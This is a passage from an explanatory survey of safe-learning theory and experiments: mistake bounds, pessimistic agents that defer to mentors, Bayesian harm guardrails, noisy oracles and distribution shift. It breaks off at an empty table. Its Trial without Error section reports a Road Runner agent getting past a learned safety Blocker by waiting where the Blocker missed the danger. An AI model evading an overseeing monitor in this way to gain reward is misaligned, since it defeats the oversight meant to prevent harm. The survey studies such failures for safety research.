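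For k mistakes and |H| hypotheses, the general bound is (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)).

| Mistakes allowed | Most "I don't know" answers with 1,024 hypotheses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 64 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 |

Sayedi and colleagues compare the problem to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With one egg, you have to go up one floor at a time. With a second egg, you can skip floors, because you can continue the search if the first one breaks.

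For a safe set, the value of this trade depends on which mistakes the learner makes, which the bound doesn't distinguish. Sayedi and colleagues give the example of a class in which exactly one case differs from the rest. A KWIK learner may have to ask about nearly every case, while a learner that assumes each case is ordinary makes one mistake and asks nothing. That mistake is a false alarm that does little harm if the odd case is the only safe one, but it is a missed violation if the odd case is the only forbidden one, as with the million actions.

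A one-sided learner can need much less feedback than a KWIK learner when a rule requires a list of attributes. Li and colleagues note that a learner that guesses "false" whenever it is unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes on such a rule with n attributes. Here "false" means forbidden, so all the mistakes are false alarms. With 20 attributes, the learner blocks at most 21 safe commands before it learns the rule, as long as somebody tells it about each one. A KWIK learner, like Rivest and Sloan's, has to be certain of both labels, and it may need a number of questions that grows at least in proportion to 2^(n/2), which is about 1,000 for 20 attributes.

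With the rising doses, a one-sided learner under the conservative rule still has to ask or refuse 1,023 times. Tolerating false alarms only lets it refuse some safe doses instead of asking about them.

If the overseer can report only what happened, and outcomes involve chance, the learner has to ask repeatedly. Li and colleagues' bound for estimating a single probability to within ε is ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) questions, or 185 for ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%. The guarantee also weakens from zero error to a probability of error of at most δ.

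### Acting on the worst plausible world

Li and colleagues designed KWIK for agents that explore. In their route-finding example, the agent provisionally assumes that a road of unknown cost is free, which encourages it to try the road. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent that makes the opposite assumption.

The agent's hypotheses are *world models*, programs that predict what it will observe and how much reward it will get after any sequence of actions. It starts with a prior probability for each model and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. A number β between 0 and 1 sets its pessimism. At each step, the agent selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds β. It then scores each policy by the lowest expected reward that any selected model predicts, and follows the policy with the highest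 score.

A pessimistic agent avoids anything new, so it learns little from its own actions. Cohen and Hutter therefore add a mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. To decide whether to defer, the agent picks one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. If that value exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses whenever the agent's best worst-case value is zero.

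Suppose a delivery robot has four world models, with probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%. They predict rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0 and 0 for a shortcut, and 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for the usual route. The robot assigns a probability of 100% to its mentor taking the shortcut, and the random margin is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2.

| Pessimism β | Models considered | Worst case, shortcut | Worst case, usual route | Robot's own choice | Decisions handed to the mentor |
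|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Shortcut | 0% |
| 80% | 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Shortcut | 3% |
| 95% | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | Usual route | 16.5% |
| 99% | 4 | 0 | 0 | None | 100% |

As β rises, the robot first stops taking the shortcut and then stops making decisions. But the table describes a single moment. Each time the mentor takes the shortcut and nothing goes wrong, the models that predicted disaster become less probable.

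Cohen and Hutter prove that for any fixed β the probability of deferring tends to zero, and that the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's. Both results are asymptotic, so they don't specify how long this takes. The agent could also still ask an unlimited number of questions, even though the probability of deferring tends to zero.

### Unprecedented events

Their main safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, including events that the designers can't describe and nobody would recognise at the time. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time, over its whole lifetime, is at least

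1 − (1 − β)/w_E.

Here w_E is the prior probability of a world model that matches the true world exactly until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish this model from the true one, so the ratio of their probabilities stays fixed. The true model is unlikely ever to lose most of its prior probability, so the zero-reward model is unlikely to either. If β is high enough, it stays among the models the agent considers. Any action that would cause E then has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either does something else or defers.

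The theorem guarantees only a high probability of no violation, and the required pessimism can be extreme. If w_E is one in a million, a 99% guarantee needs β = 0.99999999. At β = 0.95 the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee. Cohen and Hutter suggest starting with a long period in which the mentor makes all the decisions, so that the true model gains probability before the agent takes over.

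The proof applies equally to harmless events. The agent's models include one in which the first delivery by a new road is followed by zero reward forever, just as they include one in which a real catastrophe is. A very pessimistic agent therefore leaves most first-time events to its mentor. It can still outperform the mentor in familiar situations. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, and the agent learns to favour the better action at every level of β. They also cite Gaskett (2003), who found in experiments that always assuming the worst did more harm than good.

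The mentor must be available at every step and follow a policy that the agent considers possible. The guarantee prevents E altogether only if the mentor also never causes E. Cohen and Hutter don't ask the mentor to inspect the agent's plans, because someone who would never cause a disaster themselves may still fail to recognise a plan that leads to one.

The agent is an idealisation, since nobody can compute its probabilities except for very simple sets of models.

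### A cautious bound on harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses similar reasoning to vet individual actions. A guardrail estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and rejects the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold C. The true probability depends on which theory of the world is correct, which the guardrail doesn't know. Bengio and colleagues compare this situation to a committee in which one unknown member has the right theory. The highest risk any member predicts is then an upper bound on the true risk, even if the other members outvote the one who is right.

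A committee that included every conceivable theory would reject everything, so the guardrail drops the improbable ones. It ranks theories by their current probability and keeps those that hold at least a share α of the combined probability of themselves and all higher-ranked theories. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for every action,

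true probability of harm ≤ the highest probability of harm under any theory kept.

Suppose four theories have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, and predict that an action will cause harm with probability 0.1%, 1%, 20% and 90%, respectively. The probability-weighted average risk is 3.8%, so a guardrail that used the average with a threshold of 5% would allow the action. With α = 0.05, the cautious guardrail keeps the first three theories and estimates the risk at 20%. With α = 0.01, it keeps all four and estimates the risk at 90%.

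The bound assumes that the theories form a finite or countable list, that the true theory is on it with a nonzero prior, and that the guardrail can calculate the probabilities exactly. It doesn't assume that the data are independent draws. If they are, the guardrail can use a simpler rule, which is to take the estimate from the theory with the largest product of current probability and predicted harm. After enough data this estimate is never too low, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

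Neither version guarantees zero violations. Both limit the risk of each action that the guardrail permits, but these risks accumulate over many actions. If every action has a 10% chance of causing harm, the probability of harm within 25 actions is 93%. At 1% per action, it is still 22%.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, and its average reward is the number of those features that also appear in a hidden pattern. The agent sees the arms' features but has to infer the pattern from its rewards. If a single reward exceeds a certain level, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The arms with the highest average reward are therefore the most dangerous. They intended this to model situations where profit conflicts with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls and also ends if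 the guardrail rejects every arm.

They ran 10,000 episodes for different settings of α and C. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected an arm and the agent often died. Taking more risk earned more reward up to a point, but at C = 0.1 the trend began to reverse because so many episodes ended early. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so both deaths and rewards were low. Raising C didn't help much, because the guardrail overestimated the risks. At intermediate settings, it performed sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than a guardrail that averaged over the theories.

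There are 1,024 possible patterns, all equally likely at the start. For a 95% guarantee, α must therefore be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, and at 1/1,024 or above the theorem guarantees nothing. The guarantee applies only at small, cautious values of α, where the agent could do little. At larger values, the bound still held more often than the theorem required, but mostly for the safer arms. For arms with a true 50% risk of explosion, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the danger.

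The experiment is small, and its rewards and dangers coincide by design, so it doesn't show how much a guardrail would reduce reward in other settings. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution first among their open problems. They note that some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful, and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could help. In the theorem itself, the overseer only supplies data about harm.

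### Asking about unfamiliar inputs

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) do without Bayesian calculations in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* because they are hard to carry out. In each of T rounds, their agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what he would do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent's probability of surviving the whole run is the product of the chances for the actions taken. Regret is the mentor's probability of survival minus the agent's. The agent never observes the chances and learns only from the mentor's answers.

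Their first theorem shows that if an agent asks the mentor in a share of rounds that tends to zero as runs get longer, its regret tends to 1 in the worst case. The agent then almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof divides the inputs, numbers between 0 and 1, into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and an answer about one section gives no information about the others. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, the agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong in about half of them. If the slope of the danger is 1, each wrong action carries at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe, but the agent's chance of surviving the whole run is below 1 in 50,000.

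Avoiding this result requires two assumptions. Plaut and colleagues call the first *local generalization*. If the agent handles an input x by copying the mentor's action on another input x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe drops by at most L times the distance between the two inputs. The negative theorem holds even under this assumption, so it isn't sufficient alone. The second is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless. The second assumption holds if the class has finite VC dimension and the inputs are random draws that aren't too concentrated in any one region. It also holds for inputs chosen by an adversary if the class has finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter measure of complexity that is infinite even for thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1.

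The agent then combines two methods:

- It keeps a weight for each candidate policy and acts on one picked at random in proportion to the weights. In a random sample of rounds it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of the policies that disagree with him.
- It also asks whenever the current input is far from every earlier input for which the mentor is known to have taken the proposed action.

The first method makes mistakes rare, while the second keeps the loss from each one small. If n numbers describe each input, then over T rounds regret shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)), ignoring logarithms, and the share of rounds in which the learner asks a question shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(4n+2)). The table evaluates these powers for a million rounds. The full bounds also contain constants, so the values show how the rates scale but don't predict performance.

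| Numbers describing an input | Share of rounds with a question | Regret | Increase in run length that halves the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 64 times |
| 5 | 53% | 28% | 4.2 million times |
| 10 | 72% | 52% | 4.4 trillion times |

The mentor's workload eventually becomes negligible, but under the theorem this could take impractically long when inputs have more than a few dimensions.

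Unlike the conservative rule, this guarantee allows the agent to make more and more mistakes as runs get longer. The total danger those mistakes add tends to zero, but only if mistakes near familiar inputs are mild. If a dose just below the limit is harmless and one just above it always kills, no value of L satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues show that if every departure from the mentor's choice is fatal, no agent can succeed in general with so few questions, even with random inputs and a finite VC dimension.

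The mentor has to answer immediately and follow one fixed policy. The mentor may make mistakes, but the agent's safety is measured against the mentor's. If the mentor would eventually cause a catastrophe, zero regret gives little assurance that the agent is safe, and Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to build a system for which no reliable mentor exists.

### High reward as well as survival

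An agent that avoids catastrophe may still achieve very little. Plaut, Zhu and Russell ended their paper by asking whether an agent could also earn high reward when its actions have permanent effects and it gets only one attempt. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can, under similar assumptions.

Regret is now the difference between the total rewards that the mentor and the agent would collect from the same starting state. This comparison is demanding because an agent that falls into a trap early loses reward for the rest of the run. Plaut and colleagues show that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in every environment of this kind also earns nearly as much as the mentor. The guarantee has to cover every such environment, because in a single one an agent could stay safe by standing still and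 earn nothing.

Total regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than T, so the average loss per round and the share of rounds with a question tend to zero. Total regret grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For n = 1 and a million rounds, again ignoring constants, the average loss is about 3% per round. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the mentor always earns 1, and a catastrophe ends all reward, a loss of that size still allows a 6% chance of catastrophe in the first half of the run.

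Earlier work by Maillard and colleagues and by Kosoy proved guarantees of this type only for environments with finitely many states, where an agent can eventually ask about every state. Kosoy's agent can do better than copy its mentor, approaching the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states, so their agent may never see the same state twice and has to rely on similarity between states.

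### When nobody answers

A mentor may not be available for every deployed system. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that can decline to act but has nobody to ask. In each round, the agent either abstains, which always earns 0, or commits to a policy it learned earlier. Committing earns at most 1 but may lose any amount. The agent sees the reward only if it commits, so it learns nothing by abstaining.

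The agent knows that its policy works for one familiar input, and it measures how unfamiliar any other input is by its distance from that one. Rewards change by at most L per unit of distance, so committing at distance R loses at most L × R on average. Liaw and Plaut prove that if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough to make the average distance infinite, an agent that always commits in the first round, whatever the distance, can have infinite expected regret from that round alone.

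The algorithm abstains outside a trusted region around the familiar input, and the region is larger for longer runs. Inside the region, the agent commits unless its evidence shows that committing does harm. This is the reverse of the conservative rule, so the agent will make some harmful commitments, and the algorithm controls only how much harm they do. The agent's average regret per round tends to zero when the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, though the bound grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

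The method works only if some inputs are familiar enough for the agent to test safely. Liaw and Plaut show this with a run of T rounds in which every input lies at distance T. Committing might always earn 1, or it might always earn 1 − LT, and the agent can't find out which without trying. One attempt loses LT − 1 if committing is harmful, while never trying forfeits T if it is safe. So whatever the agent does, its worst-case regret grows at least in proportion to T.

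## Theorems on wrong answers and wrong assumptions

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the oracle answers correctly, that the hypothesis class contains the true safe set S, and that the examples labeled safe are safe. Without these assumptions, the closure may extend beyond S.

### How one wrong answer spreads

In the dose example, the highest safe dose was 0.7 and the learner's second query was about 0.75. Suppose the oracle wrongly answers "safe" to that query. The learner now searches between 0.75 and 1, and the oracle correctly answers "forbidden" to each of the remaining eight queries. The closure is [0, 0.75], so the learner certifies every toxic dose up to 0.75. No later answer contradicts the wrong one, because bisection makes no more queries below 0.75.

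A false example does similar damage. Suppose a machine is safe when both dials are between 0 and 10, and somebody records the forbidden setting (20, 20) as safe. The smallest box around the examples then grows to about four times the area of the safe region, so about three quarters of the box is forbidden, and more examples can't shrink it.

A wrong "forbidden" can also cause a missed violation, depending on the hypothesis class. If the oracle wrongly forbids a dose of 0.5, the learner certifies only doses below 0.5 and merely loses coverage. But in the class where at most one of a million actions is forbidden, the same mistake can make the learner certify a forbidden action. Suppose action 8 is forbidden and the oracle wrongly forbids action 5. The only remaining hypothesis forbids 5 and permits everything else, so the learner certifies action 8.

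The learner can protect itself against wrong "forbidden" answers by ignoring all "forbidden" answers. It then certifies the intersection of all hypotheses that contain the cases confirmed as safe, and S is always one of those hypotheses. With doses, the learner loses nothing, since the certified set depends only on the highest dose confirmed as safe. With the million actions, it can no longer use its shortcut and has to confirm each action separately.

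### Asking more than once

If the oracle wrongly labels a forbidden case "safe" with probability 1%, independently for each query, the chance of at least one such error in 200 queries about forbidden cases is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%.

If the learner asks about each case three times and requires three "safe" answers, the risk of admitting a given forbidden case falls to 0.01³, or one in a million. Over 200 such cases, the total risk is about 0.02%. The rule at most triples the number of questions, since the learner can stop asking about a case at the first "forbidden". If the oracle errs equally often on safe cases, the rule also wrongly rejects 1 − 0.99³ of them, or about 3%.

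Requiring four "safe" answers out of five gives both a lower risk and fewer false alarms than requiring three out of three, so requiring unanimity isn't always the best use of extra questions.

| "Safe" answers required | Risk of a missed violation in 200 forbidden cases | Safe cases wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 87% | 1% |
| 2 of 3 | 5.8% | 0.03% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.02% | 3% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.1% |

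These figures assume that the oracle's errors are independent. Kalai, Kanade and Mansour (2009) make this assumption explicit in *Reliable Agnostic Learning*. Their oracle draws a fresh answer every time, so it may call the same case safe once and forbidden the next. A tired expert who occasionally presses the wrong button may behave like this.

An expert who misunderstands the rule or a simulator with a bug gives the same wrong answer every time. If the oracle always says "safe" on a fixed 1% of forbidden cases, the risk of admitting at least one of 200 randomly chosen forbidden cases stays at 87%, however often the learner repeats its questions. If the oracle is permanently wrong about only 0.1% of forbidden cases, repetition still can't reduce the risk below 18%.

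Theorists have studied such errors separately. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) cites query models with persistent noise from 1999 and work on faulty teachers from 2009. Asking about different cases can help when the errors are scattered. For example, a learner could require the oracle to approve three different doses at or above a given dose before certifying it. This fails if the oracle is wrong about a whole range, such as every dose from 0.7 to 0.75. A second oracle helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes.

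### What remains of "never"

Suppose the oracle errs on every case with some probability strictly between 0 and 1, independently each time. Then every finite record of answers has a positive probability under every hypothesis, so no record rules out any hypothesis. A learner that must never admit a forbidden case can therefore certify only the cases it could have certified before asking anything. Repeating questions can make the probability of missing a violation arbitrarily small, but not zero.

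The learner can still guarantee that it never admits a forbidden case if there is a firm limit on the number of wrong answers. If at most k answers are wrong, the learner keeps every hypothesis that conflicts with at most k answers. S is among these, so their intersection is certain to be safe. Suppose at most 100 of 10,000 doses recorded as "safe" are toxic. The learner discards the 100 highest and certifies every dose up to the next highest. At least one of the top 101 doses is truly safe, so every dose the learner certifies is safe too, and it loses only about 1% of its coverage. An average error rate of 1% isn't enough, because a sample may then contain more than 100 errors.

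In the malicious noise model, an adversary replaces each example with probability β, using any example and label it likes, so it can choose the errors that do the most damage. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) presents Kearns and Li's result that no learner can guarantee a total error of ε if β is at least ε/(1 + ε). For ε = 1%, this threshold is about 0.99%.

The proof needs only two cases and two hypotheses. Both hypotheses permit case A, but only one permits case B, which makes up a share ε of all cases. The adversary controls a share β of the examples and uses them all to present B with the wrong label. Correctly labelled examples of B then appear with frequency (1 − β)ε and wrongly labelled ones with frequency β. These are equal when β = ε/(1 + ε), so the data look the same whichever hypothesis is true. An ordinary learner has to guess, while a one-sided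 learner can forbid B and give up a share ε of its coverage. The share of cases an adversary can put in doubt this way grows with the noise, and is about 11% when the adversary controls 10% of examples.

A learner can forbid doubtful cases only if it is allowed to output a set that excludes them. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) considers a class in which exactly one of k cases is safe. If an adversary corrupts a share η of the examples, a learner that must name one case can't guarantee an expected error below η, even if it chooses at random. Naming the wrong case as safe admits a forbidden one, so a learner that must never do this would have to be allowed to name none.

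Text generation has a similar trade-off between validity and coverage. Hanneke and colleagues mention avoiding hallucinations as one use of one-sided guarantees. In the standard model, an adversary picks a language (a set of valid strings) from a countable list and reveals its members one at a time. From some point on, the generator must produce only new valid strings. In *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination*, Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues (2025) also let the adversary insert invalid strings and omit valid ones. They prove that generation is possible for every countable list exactly when the share of invalid strings tends to zero.

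Coverage, the share of the language a generator eventually produces, is more fragile than validity. With clean data, a generator can cover at least an eighth of the language, by one measure. Mehrotra and colleagues show that no generator can guarantee a positive share once the data contains infinitely many invalid strings, however rare they are. Coverage becomes possible again if the share of invalid strings tends to zero and the adversary has to present the language in roughly a fixed order, such as simple strings before complex ones. Even the guarantee of validity is much weaker than a guarantee of no invalid outputs, because it allows any finite number of them at the start and doesn't require the generator to detect when they have ended.

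### When no hypothesis is right

A learner can also certify forbidden cases from correct answers if its hypothesis class is wrong. Suppose doses up to 0.3 are safe, doses between 0.3 and 0.4 are forbidden, and doses from 0.4 to 0.7 are safe again. The learner still assumes that all safe doses form a single interval starting at zero. It makes the same ten queries as before and receives the same answers, all correct, so it certifies [0, 0.6992], which includes the forbidden doses between 0.3 and 0.4.

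One query inside the gap would expose the problem by emptying the version space, since no interval from zero contains 0.5 and excludes 0.35. A program has to treat an empty version space as an error. The intersection of no sets is by convention the whole domain, so a literal implementation of the conservative rule would permit everything. Twenty random checks within the certified range would have a 95% chance of hitting this gap but could easily miss a narrower one.

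Kalai and colleagues drop the assumption that the class contains the truth. They build on *agnostic learning*, in which the learner must come within ε of the lowest total error that any hypothesis in the class achieves. In their version, *positive reliable learning*, the learner must with probability at least 1 − δ satisfy two conditions:

- its rate of missed violations is at most ε;
- its rate of false alarms is at most ε above the lowest rate among hypotheses in the class that have no missed violations.

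The class must include the hypothesis that forbids everything, so that there is always something to compare with.

With evenly spread doses, an agnostic learner would choose roughly [0, 0.7], which misses violations on 10% of doses and makes no other errors. A reliable learner competes with [0, 0.3], the largest interval that misses none. That interval gives false alarms on doses from 0.4 to 0.7, which are 30% of the total. The learner loses almost half of its coverage because its class can't exclude only the gap between 0.3 and 0.4.

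Kalai and colleagues turn any agnostic learner into a reliable one by altering its data. They keep each "safe" label with probability 1/2 + ε/4 and otherwise change it to "forbidden". Permitting a safe case then reduces the expected error by only ε/2, while permitting a forbidden case adds a full error. Permitting a forbidden case therefore counts 2/ε times as much as forbidding a safe one. At ε = 2%, the factor is 100, the penalty a commenter suggested for the burrito classifier. The agnostic learner must also be accurate to within ε²/2, which is 0.02% at that ε.

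The definition measures errors against the labels the learner receives, so it offers limited protection against wrong labels. If the oracle always calls some forbidden case safe, permitting that case doesn't count as an error. Randomly labeling safe cases as forbidden can remove the coverage guarantee. Suppose every safe case has a 1% chance of a "forbidden" label. Every hypothesis that permits anything common enough to arise then appears to miss some violations, so the learner is compared only with the hypothesis that forbids everything, and may forbid everything itself.

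Kalai and colleagues also define a tolerant version with chosen limits on both error rates. A 1% limit on missed violations would put the true safe set back among the candidates the learner is compared with, but the learner could also admit real violations up to that limit. Their algorithm for this version uses a pair of half-spaces, one for each label, and answers "?" in between. It assumes that cases are spread evenly over a ball, and its running time is exponential in 1/ε.

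Learning from safe examples alone also becomes less certain when the class is wrong. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) studies a learner that picks a hypothesis that permits as little as possible while still fitting its safe samples. It bounds the missed violations in terms of OPT, the smallest share of cases on which a hypothesis in the class disagrees with the truth. A slightly wrong class therefore leads to a limited but nonzero rate of violations.

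### Between ordinary and agnostic learning

Kalai and colleagues prove that reliable learning is computationally no harder than agnostic learning and no easier than PAC learning. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, give evidence that its difficulty lies strictly between the two. Efficient algorithms can reliably learn parity rules, which depend on whether an odd number of certain attributes are present. Nobody knows an efficient agnostic algorithm for these rules, and several cryptographic systems rely on the difficulty of learning parities from noisy data.

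A conjunction permits a case only if it has every attribute on a list. Conjunctions are easy to learn if the true rule is a conjunction. Without that assumption, an efficient positive reliable learner for conjunctions would solve the problem of PAC learning DNF formulas, which permit a case if it meets at least one of several conjunctions. That problem has been open since Valiant's 1984 paper.

Rules that require *at least one* attribute on a list show the opposite pattern. They needed exponentially many safe examples, but *Distribution-Independent Reliable Learning*, by Kanade and Thaler, gives a simple polynomial-time algorithm that uses forbidden ones. The learner starts with every attribute on its list and removes those that appear in any forbidden example. The number of examples it needs is proportional to n/ε² for n attributes. This learner permits whatever the evidence doesn't exclude,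 so if the true rule is in the class, all its errors are forbidden cases that it permits. It qualifies as reliable because those errors are rare, but it violates the condition C ⊆ S.

Kanade and Thaler's main result concerns majority rules, which permit a case if it has more than half of the attributes on a list. Ignoring logarithms in the exponent, their algorithm takes about 2^√n steps, while no known agnostic algorithm had an exponent that grew more slowly than n. The algorithm uses linear programming to fit a polynomial to the examples. The polynomial must stay close to −1 on forbidden examples but can be arbitrarily large on safe ones, which allows a much lower degree than approximating the rule closely on both sides. The method doesn't cover every half-space, because some still need a degree proportional to n.

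Kalai and colleagues assumed that all combinations of attributes are equally likely and found a polynomial-time reliable learner for DNF formulas that uses membership queries. It learns a conjunction-like piece, adds it to the certified set, and repeats this on the cases it still forbids. If the best formula has ten conjunctions and ε is 1%, 53 rounds are enough.

### Rejecting unfamiliar cases

A bound on the miss rate may no longer hold when the mix of cases changes, as it does for Servedio's animal in the rain forest. Goldwasser and colleagues addressed this problem in 2020 with *PQ learning*. The learner receives labelled cases from an old distribution P and unlabelled cases from a new one, Q. It may reject any case instead of classifying it. With high probability, it must misclassify at most a share ε of cases from Q and reject at most a share ε of cases from P. This assumes that the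 correct label for each case does not change and that the true rule belongs to the class.

The guarantee limits rejections on P, even though the learner will work on Q, because the learner may have to reject every case if Q contains only unfamiliar ones. The rejection rate on Q is at most ε plus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of cases. If 20% of new cases are of kinds that never arose before and the rest have the old mix, a learner with ε = 1% rejects at most 21%. Being allowed to reject cases keeps errors rare after any change in the inputs, but the learner may reject more cases when the change is larger. Kalai and Kanade note that the learner provably needs both the option to reject and the unlabelled cases.

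Kalai and Kanade prove that a class is efficiently PQ-learnable exactly when it is efficiently learnable by reliable learners for both kinds of error. Their algorithm is called Slice-and-Dice.

1. It trains an ordinary classifier on labelled cases from P.
2. It "slices" the cases into those that the classifier calls safe and those it calls forbidden.
3. In each slice, it trains a reliable learner to find a region that contains cases from Q but almost none from P, and rejects that region.
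4. It repeats this "dicing" until it finds no further region worth rejecting.

The slices help reveal mistakes. In the "safe" slice, nearly all cases from P are safe, so if many cases from Q are forbidden, the true rule separates those cases from P. A reliable learner must then find a region that separates them nearly as well. If only missed violations matter, the learner can skip the other slice. With ε = 1%, dicing one slice takes at most about 920 rounds.

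For the converse, Kalai and Kanade give a PQ learner the forbidden examples as P and the safe ones as Q. The PQ learner may reject only a few forbidden cases, so it must recognise nearly all of them. The learner built from it permits every case that the PQ learner calls safe or rejects.

A system could also reject the whole new batch when the distribution seems to have changed. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that this is computationally no easier than judging each case if the learner must work for every P. For half-spaces, both tasks are at least as hard as PAC learning an intersection of many half-spaces, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for that even with two half-spaces.

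Assumptions about P can avoid this obstacle. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives a PQ learner for half-spaces when P is Gaussian and the labels are correct. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) extends such results to decision trees built from half-spaces.

Membership queries avoid it without any assumption about P or Q. Klivans and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for half-spaces that makes all its queries before it sees the new cases. It queries random points and averages them, reversing those on the forbidden side, to estimate the direction of the boundary. It then classifies only the cases far enough from the estimated boundary that the error in the estimate doesn't matter. For the rest, it stretches the space so that more of them lie far from the boundary, and starts again.

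With probability at least 1 − δ, every classification the algorithm makes is correct, so it also meets Rivest and Sloan's definition and needs no examples from Q. When applied to safe examples alone, it appears to answer a question that Hanneke and colleagues left open, whether a polynomial-time algorithm can learn half-spaces in Valiant's model. Even so, the constants in the proof allow about two billion queries for a boundary through the origin in ten dimensions, with ε = 1% and δ = 5%. The algorithm must also be free to query points far from the data, and the proof assumes that the oracle answers all of them correctly.

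## Experiments with learned safe sets

The theorems hold only under assumptions that are hard to check for a neural network or a language model, so experiments count the errors these learners make. Several papers on these experiments use "false negative" for a missed violation, the reverse of the usage in learning theory.

### Labels from a person who blocks actions

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a human oversee agents that were learning to play Atari games by trial and error. They defined one outcome in each game as a catastrophe: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. For about four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched every frame, blocked each catastrophic action before it took effect and substituted a safe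 one. A neural network called the Blocker learned to imitate these decisions, then took over for 12 to 24 hours of play at full speed.

Without oversight, the agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, they caused none in Pong and Space Invaders and still played well. In Pong, the same Blocker also stopped every catastrophe attempted by agents with other designs, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

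Saunders and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate. Their method starts with a cut-off so strict that the Blocker stops many safe actions, then relaxes it until the agent can learn the game. They saw no harm to learning compared with a baseline agent that was heavily penalized for each catastrophe but not blocked from causing it.

That baseline never became fully safe. Even an agent that had mastered Pong still attempted a catastrophe in about 1% of episodes, because further training made it forget what the penalties had taught it. Its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. The attempts stopped only when the researchers switched off both learning and random choice.

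In Road Runner, the Blocker reduced deaths fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but that would still mean about 1,600 deaths in 16 million frames. The agent could also score more by getting past the Blocker, because dying at the right moment let it replay the first level and collect more points. An early version of the Blocker kept deaths rare for most of 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker failed to detect the danger, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the network, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

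The labelling time depends on how often the agent attempts something forbidden. In Pong, the overseer needed 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and the Blocker needed 120 catastrophic examples, which comes to about 4.4 hours of labelling (0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds). If an agent already avoided the forbidden zone and tried to enter it only once in 100,000 observations, collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a dangerous ledge, the estimated labelling time is at least a year.

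### Written rules from one-bit warnings

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) uses written rules instead of a trained blocker. A language model plans a series of actions, and an oracle marks each dangerous step with a single bit, without explaining what was wrong. After a few episodes, the model reviews the record and rewrites its rules. The model's weights don't change, so only the rules carry over to the next round.

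Gallego tested the method on five gridworlds, small grid puzzles whose visible reward can differ from a hidden safety score. He also wrote five text scenarios that pose the same problems in software and office work. Each run had three rounds, with three episodes per round in the gridworlds and five in the text scenarios. He repeated every run with three random seeds.

The table gives the median hidden score and the total number of warnings in the final round of the gridworlds, with the range over the three seeds in brackets. The "reward-only" baseline rewrites its rules in the same way but never receives a warning.

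| Gridworld and violation | Safe policy's score | Claude Sonnet 4.6: score; warnings | Gemini 3 Flash: score; warnings | Reward-only score, Claude / Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
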